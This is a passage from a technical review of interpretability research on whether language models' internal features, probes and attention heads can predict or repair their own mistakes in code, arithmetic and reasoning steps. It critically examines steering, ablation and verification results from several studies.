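Tahimic and Cheng tested whether the features affect the code by adding a multiple of a feature's decoder direction to the residual stream. They used a strength of 29 for feature 11225, which they had chosen to steer towards right answers. In one case, the original function was supposed to count the characters in a string but returned zero for each one, and the steered model wrote a working loop instead. Overall, steering fixed 4.04% of the wrong answers and broke 14.66% of the right ones.

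Without steering, the model gets about 29.9 of every 100 problems right and 70.1 wrong. Steering fixes 2.83 of the wrong answers (70.1 × 0.0404) but breaks 4.38 of the right ones (29.9 × 0.1466), so the pass rate falls from 29.9% to about 28.4%. Tahimic and Cheng chose the steering strength that fixed the most wrong answers, with no penalty for breaking right ones, so weaker steering might have done less harm.

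They propose avoiding the damage by steering only when the alarm predicts a failure. The alarm they found is no use for this, because it would leave only 3 of the 116 right answers unsteered. If steering works equally well on flagged and unflagged problems, it would fix about 10.8 answers and break 16.6, compared with 11 and 17 when it is always on. Steering fixes 4.04% of wrong answers and breaks 14.66% of right ones, so it breaks even only if at least 78% of the flagged answers are wrong, since 14.66 / (14.66 + 4.04) = 0.784. Feature 14439 used in reverse would just exceed that threshold, with a gain of about one answer in 388. Even a perfect alarm would raise the pass rate by only 2.8 points.

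It's also unclear whether the 4% comes from anything specific to correctness, since a model that narrowly fails a problem may pass it after almost any disturbance. In a separate experiment, Tahimic and Cheng picked a control feature that was equally common before right and wrong answers and removed it from the model's weights. This fixed 5.5% of the wrong answers and broke 19.0% of the right ones. These results look much like those of steering towards correctness, though the comparison is rough because the interventions differ.

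They report that the steering result is statistically significant (p < 0.001). The comparison with the unsteered model means little, because at temperature 0 that model gives the same answer every time and so cannot correct any errors. Their steering control was a single feature from layer 1, far from the layer they were steering. Ferrando and colleagues ran a fairer test, comparing their features with ten random ones at the same layer and strength.

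A medical study shows why the random control matters. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to make models notice emergencies they had missed in patient messages. In Steerling-8B, a model built around named concepts, changing the concepts associated with each type of emergency fixed 17 of 85 misses and broke 25 of 47 correct detections. Changing random concepts fixed 26 and broke 29. In Qwen 2.5 7B, clamping the 20 SAE features most associated with emergencies changed nothing, although the dictionary was poor, with only about 63,000 training tokens and an average of 1,455 active features per token. Steering with a difference-in-means direction did better. At its highest strength, it fixed 19 of 79 misses and broke 4 of 65 correct detections, so it did more good than harm but left about three quarters of the misses uncorrected.

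Difference-in-means directions have also given better results for code. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* reports a method that steers Llama 3.1 8B along one direction for security and another for correctness. The researchers computed the correctness direction from about 400 pairs of programs per type of vulnerability. Both programs in a pair were secure, but only one performed the task correctly. They added each direction at the attention heads with the largest measured effect on the corresponding property. Across five types of vulnerability, functional correctness rose by 7.5% on average and the rate of vulnerable code fell by 26.9%.

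Steering reduced correctness in some cases, which the average doesn't show. For cross-site scripting, a web vulnerability, 82.3% of the steered programs were correct, which is higher than with steering for security alone but lower than the unsteered model's 90.2%. Each vulnerability type had only 51 to 70 test questions, and GPT-4.1 judged correctness, though the researchers also ran unit tests for three of the five types. Since their direction comes from finished programs, its success doesn't show that the model can foresee failure.

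Steering towards wrong answers with feature 2853 also failed. Tahimic and Cheng needed a strength of 287, and the model then filled its code with the digit 8. The tokens the feature promotes would lead us to expect this, since the feature is in the last layer and acts almost directly on the output. The control feature also ruined the code at this strength. Tahimic and Cheng accept that the separation score failed to find a feature for incorrect code.

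### Removal, attention and the chat model

To see whether the model needs a feature, Tahimic and Cheng edited its weights so that no layer could write in that feature's direction. For every matrix $\mathbf{W}$ that writes to the residual stream, they computed

$$\mathbf{W}^{new}=\mathbf{W}-\mathbf{W}\mathbf{d}^{\top}\mathbf{d}$$

where $\mathbf{d}$ is the feature's direction, written as a row of length 1. Removing feature 11225 broke 83.6% of the right answers, against 19.0% for the control feature. This is the largest effect in the study, and Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the direction is necessary for generating correct code.

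The broken answers suggest a narrower conclusion, that the edit may leave the model unable to write any program, right or wrong. After the edit, the model often wrote relevant comments but no executable code, or nothing at all. The edit stops the model from writing in a direction it uses for layout. Feature 11225 promotes spaces, tabs and comment marks, and Python uses indentation to mark which lines belong to a function. The experiment can't show whether the edit harms correct code specifically or all code, because it counts only how many right answers break, and a wrong answer that turns into an empty string is still wrong. A better control would be another formatting feature from the same layer. Removing feature 2853, the one linked to "eight", fixed 2.2% of the wrong answers, fewer than the control's 5.5%.

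Tahimic and Cheng also measured the model's attention at the last token of the prompt. Steering towards right answers raised the share going to the test cases by 14.60 percentage points, and steering towards wrong answers lowered it by 12.69. The share going to the problem description fell in both cases, by less than 8 points. They infer that success depends on attending to the tests, and advise programmers to put concrete tests ahead of long descriptions in prompts. But steering towards right answers also lowered the pass rate, and steering towards wrong answers made the model write strings of eights. A more direct test would compare the unsteered model's attention before right and wrong answers. The advice may still be sound, since the tests contain the function's name and examples of its output.

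The features partly carried over to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which passed 38.4% of the problems. The alarm's F1 there was 0.772, slightly above the 0.762 for always predicting failure. Steering fixed 2.93% of the wrong answers, or about seven programs. Tahimic and Cheng take this as evidence that chat training reuses mechanisms the base model already had. Ferrando and colleagues have much stronger evidence for the same idea. When they amplified a feature for unknown names that they had found in the base model, the chat model refused to answer almost every question.

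### Predicting failure in newer models

Later work has mostly used linear probes, which predict failure much better. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) trained a linear probe on Qwen3-4B at the same point, the last token of the prompt. On 444 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench, the probe predicted whether the first attempt would pass with an AUROC of 0.881. A probe can combine information from every dimension of the residual stream, whereas Tahimic and Cheng used one feature at a time. The model and benchmark also differ, so the gap between 0.6 and 0.881 doesn't measure how much predictive information is lost by using a dictionary.

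Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657 on these problems. When Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from the activations, the probe still reached 0.842, so most of its accuracy came from something else. Difficulty is the obvious candidate, since the benchmark mixes easy, medium and hard problems. The probe may also predict which answers will be long, because the experiment capped every attempt at 1,024 tokens. Measuring the AUROC within each level of difficulty would be a useful check.

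Di Cicco also asked whether the activations change recognisably when the model repairs its code. After each failure, the model received its previous code and the error message, with up to five attempts in total. It eventually solved only 20 of the 266 problems it had failed at first, 14 of them on the second attempt. Twenty successes were too few to estimate a direction for successful repair. The low success rate fits the idea that the probe identifies problems beyond this model's ability, because seeing the error should help more when the failure was only a slip.

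*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) offers more support for the difficulty explanation. Its probes predict success in mathematics and coding before the model starts to answer. The difficulty they measure is specific to the model, differs from human judgements, and changes with how the model generates its answer. A program could use these predictions to send each question to the model most likely to get it right, without knowing what the mistake would be.

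Tahimic and Cheng describe their study as the first to apply SAEs to superposition in code representations, but related work came earlier in 2025. Melo and colleagues had already used SAE features to classify buggy Java functions. *Risk Assessment Framework for Code LLMs via Leveraging Internal States* (2025) describes PtTrust, a system that trains an SAE without labels as the first of two steps towards predicting when a code model's output is risky. This design is meant to avoid the usual reliance on a small labelled dataset, which often produces detectors that fail on other tasks.

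Once the model has finished writing, a different kind of prediction is possible because there is code to check. In *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025) had four models read pairs of programs for the same task, one right and one wrong, and extracted a direction from the differences in their activations. They then sampled several answers to a problem and used the direction to choose one. On BigCodeBench, whose tasks call external libraries, this raised the success rate by 51.1% on average relative to the model's direct answer. Choosing at random raised it by 32.5%, so only part of the gain came from the direction.

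In a follow-up, *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) tested 576 combinations of model, data and method. The task was to choose the correct program out of four, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. On BigCodeBench, the original method chose correctly in about 40–43% of cases. Using a difference-in-means direction and averaging the activations over the whole program raised this to 71–77%. On HumanEval, which has simpler exercises, using only the last token's activations usually worked better. Accuracy also depended heavily on the data used to find the direction. With the improved method, Mistral 7B scored 73.5% on BigCodeBench when its direction came from the same benchmark, but 36.3% when it came from an extended version of MBPP.

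Part of the problem may be that the training pairs differ in more than correctness. The right program is the benchmark's own solution and the wrong one is a model's failed attempt, so a direction could capture differences in style between them. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore made small changes to correct solutions, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus, and kept the versions that failed the tests. A direction fitted to these pairs on BigCodeBench identified the correct version in 83.3% of new pairs, but identified the correct program among the benchmark's original four candidates only 19.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The equivalent direction for HumanEval succeeded on 47.6% of the original four-way choices.

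A direction can thus be good at distinguishing a program from a damaged copy and still be useless for judging an independent attempt. Ribeiro and colleagues cite Tahimic and Cheng's work, along with CodeCircuit, which uses attribution graphs. Whether their own directions represent correctness or only cues that usually accompany it is a question they leave to future research, perhaps with SAEs.

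## How models check a calculation, and why the check can miss a wrong result

A model that completes "5 + 8 =" with 13 is computing, while one that judges whether "5 + 8 = 16" is right is checking. It can check by working out 13 and comparing it with 16, but other methods take less computation. For example, an odd number plus an even number is never even, so 16 must be wrong. If the text gives the total twice, a reader can also check whether the two numbers agree. Shortcuts like these catch many mistakes without producing the right answer, but each lets some mistakes through. Most of the evidence about how models check comes from linear probes and from circuit analysis, in which researchers look for the attention heads and layers that affect an answer, with less coming from dictionaries.

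### Comparing digits instead of redoing the sum

Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, studied how four small models catch errors in short word problems. A typical prompt gave Jane 5 apples and then 8 more, followed by a worked solution. It ended with "The above reasoning is", so the model's next word was its verdict, such as "valid" or "invalid". The researchers planted an error in one of two places:

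- In the equation: "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples."
- In the final answer: "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples."

Each faulty solution had an error-free counterpart, and the model got credit for a pair only if it judged both correctly. A model that always answered "valid" would therefore score zero.

The researchers used activation patching to find which parts of the model produce the verdict. They saved activations from a run on one prompt and inserted some of them into a run on the paired prompt. If the verdict changed, those activations affected it. Testing every connection this way would take too long, so they estimated the effects from gradients. For each type of prompt, less than 0.1% of the connections were enough to reproduce the model's preference between the two verdicts. Most of these connections were in the middle layers, at the position of the final answer.

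Several of them involve what the researchers call consistency heads. One such head, in layer 12 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B, attends strongly from a digit of Jane's total to the corresponding digit in the equation when the two match. All the totals lie between 10 and 19, so the first digits always match and only the second can reveal an error. If the equation has 16 and Jane's total is 13, the head attends strongly from the 1 in 13 to the 1 in 16, but weakly from the 3 to the 6.

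A check like this should miss a mistake that the text repeats, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples," and it usually did.

| Model | Error in the equation only | Same error in both places |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 89.5% | 41.0% |

The model that was best at catching single errors was the worst at catching matching errors. All four models gave the right result every time they had to complete the equation themselves, so none of them had trouble with the arithmetic.

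The researchers then gave Qwen-2.5-1.5B prompts with matching errors and replaced the attention patterns of six consistency heads with patterns from prompts in which only the equation was wrong. Detection improved substantially, so these heads can control the verdict. But the researchers also multiplied the patterns by 3.1, which made the heads attend more strongly than normal. The patch also works by signalling a mismatch that isn't in the text, so it doesn't give the model the value of 5 + 8.

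### Why the right sum arrives too late

The connections that compute the sum are mostly in higher layers. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the six consistency heads are in layers 12 and 13, and linear probes could read the correct sum only in higher layers. Within a transformer, information moves up through the layers and forward through the text, but never back down. A head in layer 12 therefore can't use a result that first appears in a higher layer, even at an earlier token. But once the model writes out a result, such as "13", every layer can use it, which may be one reason why writing out a recalculation helps models to check.

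Bertolazzi and colleagues tested this explanation by adding the residual stream from layer 22 at the first digit of 16 to layer 1 at the second digit. Qwen reads numbers one digit at a time, so at the 1 it is already predicting the next digit, which should be 3. The addition puts that prediction at the position of the 6, well before the middle layers compare digits. The researchers report an improvement of around 81% on matching errors. They presumably mean percentage points, because 81% more than 12.4% would still be a poor score. Detection of errors in the equation alone did not fall much. Similar changes worked well in two of the other models, but Llama gained less.

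The repair tests the explanation, but the model could not make it in a normal run because layer 1 has finished before layer 22 begins. The comparison between models gives the explanation only mixed support. Probes could read the correct sum moderately well in the middle layers of both Phi-3-Mini, which caught the most matching errors, and Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B, which caught the fewest.

Another reason for caution about the circuits is that the researchers found them using only prompts that the models had judged correctly. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) shows that circuits can match a model's successes without explaining its failures. In the main test, GPT-2 Small had to choose which of two names should complete a sentence. Under one standard method, the circuits agreed with the model on at least 97% of the prompts it got right but reproduced only 11–42% of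 its errors. The account of matching errors is better supported, because the researchers tested it on the failures themselves.

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that small models became much more accurate at checking their own solutions after training on that task. The gap is therefore not fixed for models of this size.

### What dictionary features add

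Dictionary studies of arithmetic, such as Ameisen and colleagues' graph for 36 + 59, have mostly examined how a model computes an answer rather than how it checks an existing one. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied addition in three open-source transcoders and found that the only features with strong causal effects were near copies of single neurons. Ablating these features' contributions cut accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes a case in which amplifying a multiplication feature corrected a wrong step. The original attribution graphs were also poorly suited to studying checking, because they hold attention patterns fixed, and the small models above use attention to check.

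Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain attention. A head gives each pair of tokens a score, which helps to determine how much the later token (the query) attends to the earlier one (the key). If SAEs split both residual streams into features, the score splits too:

$$\text{score} \approx \sum_i\sum_j f_i(\mathbf{x}_{query})\,f_j(\mathbf{x}_{key})\;\mathbf{v}_i^{\top}\mathbf{W}_{QK}\mathbf{v}_j$$

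Here $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$ and $\mathbf{W}_{QK}$ contains the head's weights. The formula leaves out biases and whatever the SAEs fail to reconstruct. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features, so researchers can list the pairs that contribute most.

In one prompt, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether 18+5=23. The model answered "Yes", but it answered "No" when they changed the 5 to a 6. Two groups of attention heads distinguished the cases. Concordance heads attended more from "23" to the second number when the sum was right, and discordance heads did so when it was wrong. At "23", features for numbers 5 apart were active. These features raised the attention of the concordance heads and lowered that of the discordance heads when paired with the feature for "5", and did the opposite when paired with the feature for "6". The researchers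 found no clear sign that the model first calculated 18+6=24 and then compared 24 with 23.

This check is better than comparing two copies of a total because it uses a relation between the numbers in the sum. Applied to Jane's apples, it would test whether 16 is 8 more than 5, and repeating the 16 wouldn't change the result. But it may still miss some errors. The series 18, 23, 28 also goes up in fives, so "18+5=28" would be a good test of how precise these features are. Kamath and colleagues describe changing only the second number.

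The same study found a good candidate for an error feature, a "discordant statements" feature that was active when the prompt asked whether a banana is red. It fed into features for false statements about equalities, which led to the answer "No". None of these features were active when the prompt said yellow. The researchers then took the yellow prompt and, in the input to the two groups of heads, suppressed a "yellow" feature and amplified a "red" one. The answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Changing "No" to "Yes" took stronger steering, perhaps because a statement has to pass several tests to count as right, and failing any one of them makes it wrong. The researchers don't report the same interventions for the sum, so they haven't established that the "discordant statements" feature helps to judge arithmetic.

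### Checking against a target in Countdown

In all these experiments, the model judged a statement in its prompt. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, studied a model that judges its own attempts. In the number game Countdown, the player combines a few given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 8 and a target of 16, the model might write "8 + 5 - 3 = 13 - 3 = 10 (not 16)" and then "8 + 5 + 3 = 13 + 3 = 16 (this works)". The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on the game with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers and formatting, until it wrote every attempt this way, with the verdict always given by the word after the opening bracket, "this" or "not".

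The researchers worked backwards from the model's verdict and forwards from the prompt. They trained linear probes on the residual stream at the end of each attempt to detect whether the model had found a solution. After the first few layers, the probes were usually more than 90% accurate. Adding a probe's direction to the residual stream could make the model output that it had succeeded when its result was 52 and the target was 46, although the study gives only a few examples. In each layer, the researchers also selected the 50 MLP output vectors closest to the probe's "solved" direction. Many of these promote words such as "success" and "correctly". Switching off these vectors made the model less certain but on average did not change its verdict.

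They also looked for attention heads that put at least 10% of their attention on the target number when an attempt was correct. They found 33 out of 576, nearly all in the first 22 layers, and ranked them by how strongly each head's weights would activate the "solved" vectors. Switching off the top three, all in layer 17, disabled the check. On 300 problems it had previously solved, the model now almost always labelled the right solution "not" and kept searching. Other rankings produced different sets of heads that also disabled the check when switched off, most with 8 to 17 heads. The three heads are therefore an important part of the mechanism but not all of it.

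Disabling the heads made the model reject correct answers but didn't make it accept wrong ones. The heads seem to signal that the result matches the target, and the model seems to write "not" when that signal is missing.

Comparing a result with the target doesn't test whether the arithmetic is right. In one of the study's examples, which the researchers use to illustrate steering, the numbers are 3, 87 and 38, and the target is 46. Without any intervention, the model wrote "87 - 38 - 3 = 116 - 3 = 113 (not 46)". But 87 − 38 is 49, and 49 − 3 is 46, so the model had found the solution and rejected it. It compared 113 with 46 correctly, but it had made a mistake in the subtraction.

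The researchers repeated the experiment on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a larger, general reasoning model, after showing it five worked examples. They switched off 351 of its 1,920 heads and mostly saw what they call partial success, in which the model first labelled a correct solution "not" but then recovered, for example by writing "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." They take this as a hint of a larger checking circuit. A simpler possibility is that the same heads were working again by the time the model wrote "Wait", since the researchers describe switching them off whenever a verdict was due.

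### The right digit inside a wrong answer

Catching an error like 87 − 38 = 116 requires some sign that the calculation itself went wrong. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) looked for such a sign in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, using errors the model made itself instead of planted ones. The model added pairs of three-digit numbers with totals below 1,000. It got 1.04% of about 320,000 sums wrong, and nearly every wrong answer had the wrong hundreds digit.

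In the sum 351 + 482 = 833, the tens column is 5 + 8, which carries 1 into the hundreds. The hundreds digit is hard to get right because the model has to allow for this carry before it writes the tens digit. If it misses the carry, it writes 7 instead of 8.

The researchers trained probes on 800 sums, half of which the model got wrong, using the residual stream at the equals sign. Some probes predicted the hundreds digit that the model was about to write, and others predicted the correct one. Both kinds reached more than 90% accuracy in the last layers. A probe that copied the model's answer would be correct on only half the sums. To reach 90%, a probe must be right on at least 80% of the sums that the model gets wrong.

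The type of probe mattered. One that treated the digit as a position along a straight line failed, but one that treated it as an angle on a circle did well:

$$\hat{y}=\frac{10}{2\pi}\,\text{atan2}(\mathbf{w}_1\cdot\mathbf{x},\;\mathbf{w}_2\cdot\mathbf{x})$$

With this probe, an angle of 252° means 7 and an angle of 288° means 8.

The researchers then built error detectors. Some compared two probes and raised an alarm if they disagreed, such as when one gave 7 and the other 8. Another was a small network that they trained directly to predict whether the model was right. Most detectors were more than 90% accurate, and some came close to 95%. They predict errors in advance, using activations from before the model produces the wrong digit. At the model's natural error rate, only about one alarm in six would be real, even if a detector caught 95% of wrong sums and flagged 5% of right ones.

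The probes might be doing the addition themselves, in which case their success would not show that the model has the right answer and writes something else. Sun and colleagues argue against this explanation because probes could already read the digits of both numbers at layer 5 but could not predict the correct total well until much later. They conclude that the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the result.

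In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) suggest what that information might be. They had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers and found that its errors were typically off by one because of a wrong carry. They propose that the model estimates a continuous "carry potential" for each digit. To calculate the potential, divide the sum of the first column to the digit's right by 10, the next by 100, and so on, then add the results. Rounding the potential down gives the true carry. For the hundreds digit of 351 + 482, the potential is 13/10 + 3/100 = 1.33, so the carry is 1. For 351 + 442, it is 9/10 + 3/100 = 0.93, so the carry is 0.

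An error occurs when noise pushes the estimate across a whole number. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, the model would get the carry wrong about once in 2,000 attempts at the first sum but about once in four attempts at the second. When the estimate is near a whole number, the activations contain a reliable column total and an ambiguous carry, and a probe can learn to read either digit from them. On this account, the model has the components of the right answer but does not compute that answer and then ignore it. Wen and colleagues corrected some errors by checking whether the decoded column total and carry potential were consistent.

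In some failures, the model recalls the numbers it needs but doesn't combine them. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) examined DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 on problems that require recalling two numbers and adding them. When the models failed, both numbers were still readable but the sum was almost absent. The sum appeared among the most readable numbers 10 to 16 times as often when the model answered correctly. Even when probes can read an answer, it may have little effect on what the model writes. In *Beyond the Readout* (2026), replacing one such representation with its counterpart from a different sum produced the other sum's full answer in only 3.2–6.4% of cases, although it did influence the next digit.

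### From an alarm to a repair

Sun and colleagues also tested their detectors on written-out reasoning. They took addition-only problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, and put in random three-digit numbers. The model wrote each step as an equation. Detectors trained only on bare sums were about 85% accurate on these steps, nearly as accurate as detectors trained on the steps. When the model reasoned in ordinary prose, the best detector was 72% accurate.

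They then used a detector to prompt corrections. It flagged 200 of 685 steps, of which 178 were wrong and 22 were right. After each flagged step, they added a message such as "That step looks suspicious. Let's re-do just this step:" and repeated the equation up to the equals sign. The best wordings fixed 11.8% of the flagged errors (21 of 178) and left all 22 right steps unchanged. A more forceful message, which began "That's definitely wrong", fixed only 16 errors and made one right step wrong. Because only 22 right steps were tested, the true rate at which the best wordings make right steps wrong could be as high as about 13%. Roughly half of the 685 steps were wrong, so the 21 repairs fixed only about 6% of all the errors.

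*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) found a similar gap between detecting errors and correcting them when the errors were inserted deliberately. Replacing a corrupted value in the reasoning cut the share of cases that a probe flagged from 96–100% to 32–39%, but accuracy did not improve in proportion.

In the Gemma experiment, most repairs probably failed because the model had to repeat the calculation that had gone wrong. After "351 + 482 =", it again had to choose the hundreds digit before writing anything about the tens. One message introduced a step-by-step calculation but also ended at the equals sign, which left no room for the steps. That message fixed the fewest errors. A fairer test would let the model write 5 + 8 = 13 first, so that the carry is already in the text when it chooses the hundreds digit.

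## Signs of a wrong reasoning step among the active features

A reasoning step can be wrong even when its arithmetic is right, and a detector that only checks for arithmetic errors would miss it. When Llama 3.1 8B Instruct evaluated the expression `(7*((5+9)+7))`, it added 5 and 9 to get 14 and then multiplied 14 by 7 to get 98. Both calculations are correct, but the brackets require adding 7 to the 14 before multiplying, so the model's final answer of 105 was wrong.

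*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, a paper at ICLR 2026, introduced Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV). CRV measures how many dictionary features are active, how strongly, and how they influence one another, instead of searching for a feature that means "wrong". A classifier then learns which patterns tend to accompany mistakes.

### From a reasoning step to a verdict

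The researchers first trained a transcoder for each of the model's MLP layers on 10 billion tokens of text. Each transcoder has 131,072 features and keeps only the 128 most active at each token. They then replaced the MLPs with the transcoders and used this modified model for the rest of the analysis.

For each step of a solution, the researchers built an attribution graph at the step's last token. The graph starts from the most probable next tokens, ten at most, and traces influence back through up to 4,096 features to the tokens of the text. At the last token of "7 * 14 = 98", the model has already written 98 and is predicting what comes next, so the graph includes the calculation of 98 only to the extent that it affects that prediction, although the researchers describe these graphs as execution traces of the reasoning.

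They then cut each graph down to the parts that carry about 80% of the influence on the output, and summarised it in a few dozen numbers:

- Overall statistics include the number of active features, the probability of the likeliest next token, and the entropy, which measures how evenly the probability spreads over the candidates.
- Node statistics include how active and how influential the features are, and how many of them are in each layer.
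- Layout statistics include the share of possible connections that exist, whether influence passes through a few hubs, and the length of the shortest path from the text to the output.

The last stage is a gradient boosting classifier, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the mistakes of the earlier ones. It receives only the summary, so it can learn that a very active feature is a sign of a wrong step, but not that the feature concerns multiplication.

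The layout of the graph matters least, although the researchers call the patterns structural fingerprints. The AUROC on arithmetic fell from 0.925 to 0.909 without the layout statistics and to 0.883 without the node statistics. No group of statistics was essential, which suggests that the groups contain much of the same information.

### Which steps count as wrong

Two of the three datasets consist of generated expressions with 3, 5, 7 or 10 operators. The arithmetic expressions add, subtract and multiply single-digit numbers, and the Boolean ones combine True and False with "and", "or" and "not". The third is the GSM8K test set.

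A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, labelled every step as correct or incorrect after seeing the problem, the right answer and the earlier steps. For the generated expressions, the researchers also checked the steps with a program. For example, if the problem was (3+5)\*2 and the first step was 3+5 = 8, they prompted the original model to restate the expression, which should give 8\*2. The step passed if the restated expression had the same value as the original expression. They kept only the steps on which Llama's label and the program's result agreed.

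Four of the researchers also labelled about 700 steps by hand. They agreed with each other on 87.3% of steps and with the judge on 84.1%. Because most steps are correct, much of this agreement could arise by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.42 among the humans and 0.26 between the humans and the judge. Most disagreements were about steps after the first mistake, where a calculation can be correct but start from a wrong number. The researchers therefore discarded all steps after the first wrong one.

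This leaves at most one wrong step per solution, so we can compare the labels with the model's final answers. The researchers generated 40,000 arithmetic expressions, and the published accuracies imply that about 9,250 of the solutions ended in a wrong answer, but the dataset contains only about 1,870 wrong steps. The agreement rule seems to have removed the first mistake from at least four fifths of the failed solutions. The researchers acknowledge that it removes more wrong steps than right ones. The mistakes that remain are probably the clearest, and may be easier to detect than the ones removed.

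GSM8K has the opposite problem. The model got about 320 of the 1,319 test questions wrong, but the judge labelled about 580 steps incorrect, so at least 260 of those steps must come from solutions that reached the right answer. In each case, either the model recovered from a mistake or the judge mislabelled a correct step, and there was no program to check the judge's labels for this dataset.

### How many false alarms come with each caught error

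CRV had a higher AUROC than every baseline on all three datasets. The strongest baselines were scores that need no training and use only the model's output probabilities. The last two columns of the table show how many correct steps a detector flags for each wrong step it catches, if its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the wrong ones.

| Dataset | Wrong steps | AUROC of CRV | AUROC of best baseline | False alarms per caught error, CRV | False alarms per caught error, random flags |
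|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 0.925 | 0.765 | 32 | 82 |
| Boolean | 0.2% | 0.759 | 0.588 | 416 | 499 |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 0.702 | 0.626 | 12 | 14 |

The published base rates and false positive rates give the number of false alarms for each error caught. Of 10,000 arithmetic steps, 120 are wrong. At a threshold that catches 95% of wrong steps, CRV catches 114 of them but also flags 37.09% of the 9,880 correct steps. That is 3,664 false alarms, or 32 for each error caught. On GSM8K, CRV at a threshold that catches 95% of wrong steps is hardly better than flagging 95% of all steps at random.

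The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which is roughly the precision averaged over all thresholds, was 28.9% on arithmetic and 14.3% on GSM8K. Random scoring would give about 1.2% and 6.6%. CRV therefore ranks arithmetic steps quite well, even though most of its alarms would be false.

The Boolean figures are uncertain because the test set contains only about 50 wrong steps. The threshold for catching 95% of them depends on the two or three hardest to detect. When the researchers trained the transcoders further on chat data, the false positive rate fell from 79% to 67%, but the AUROC barely changed.

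### Weak probes and an early signal

CRV beat linear probes by a wide margin, but the probes were probably much weaker than they could have been. On arithmetic, a probe trained on the average activations of each step had an AUROC of 0.542, and a small neural network did no better. Among probes trained at every layer, those for Boolean logic and GSM8K worked best at layer 0, which holds the token embeddings. At that layer, the average activation reflects which tokens the step contains but not how they relate to one another. A probe that does best there has probably failed to learn from the later layers. The probes also had thousands of dimensions to fit and few errors to learn from, around 200 for Boolean logic.

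Other work, such as the detectors for Gemma 2 2B's wrong sums, suggests that activations contain a much stronger signal. In *ReProbe*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on the internal states of Qwen3-8B to detect wrong steps in its solutions. With hidden states as input, it reached an AUPR of 65–67% on GSM8K, where 6.1% of steps were wrong. CRV's AUPR of 14.3% was measured on steps with a similar error rate, but with a different model and judge, and Ni and colleagues had about 32,000 labelled solutions for training. Still, a simple baseline, the probability the model gives its own tokens, had an AUPR of 10.6% in their study and 8.0% in the CRV study, so the two sets of steps seem about equally hard. The probe's better training therefore probably explains much of the gap.

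Logistic regression, the same simple type of classifier as the linear probe, did clearly better on GSM8K with the graph statistics (AUROC 0.738) than with raw activations (0.559). With few labelled errors, a short summary of the active features may be easier to learn from than thousands of dimensions.

It's less clear that this signal comes from the mistake itself. The researchers also built the graphs at the last token before the step. On GSM8K, the AUROC was 0.703 before the model wrote the step and 0.702 after, so CRV predicts failure there and may only be measuring difficulty. On arithmetic, the AUROC rose from 0.860 to 0.925, so the finished step adds information, but most of the signal was already present.

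*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for whole solutions. In a sample of only 89 solutions from Qwen2.5-3B, activations from the first step predicted success with an AUROC of 0.787, and those from the last step with 0.754. The paper interprets the early signal as a sign that the model knows its reasoning will fail, but a hard question could produce the same result.

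Difficulty can't explain all of CRV's success on arithmetic, because CRV kept its lead when the researchers tested expressions with 5, 7 and 10 operators separately. But they did not test a baseline that uses only properties of the text, such as the step's length or position in the solution. Position could matter because the amount of preceding text affects the size of the graph.

The patterns also transfer badly between tasks. On GSM8K, a classifier trained on arithmetic had an AUROC of 0.570, and one trained on Boolean logic had 0.444, which is worse than guessing. Transfer between the two kinds of expression was better, at 0.696 from Boolean logic to arithmetic and 0.616 in the other direction. The researchers conclude that different kinds of reasoning fail in different ways. But the classifier may instead be learning which steps are risky in each dataset, which would also transfer poorly.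 Training on all three datasets together gave 0.905 on arithmetic, 0.706 on GSM8K and only 0.652 on Boolean logic, so a shared classifier is possible with some loss of performance. Neither result suggests a general signal that a step is wrong.

### An ordinary feature active at the wrong moment

The researchers used CRV to look for the cause of the model's mistake in evaluating `(7*((5+9)+7))`. The classifier flagged the step "7 * 14 = 98", and its most important statistics indicated an unusually active feature late in the model. In the graph, they found feature 91814, a last-layer transcoder feature associated with multiplication. When they reran the solution up to the mistake and clamped this feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and then 7 * 21 = 147, which is correct.

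Feature 91814 represents multiplication, which is often the right step, so it isn't an error feature. The expression `((7*(5+9))+7)` has the same numbers and operations but different brackets. Its correct steps are 14, 98 and 105, so multiplying after the 14 is right and we'd expect the feature to be active there. Clamping it to zero might well cause a mistake. The feature means the same thing in both cases, and whether its activity is a problem depends only on the expression.

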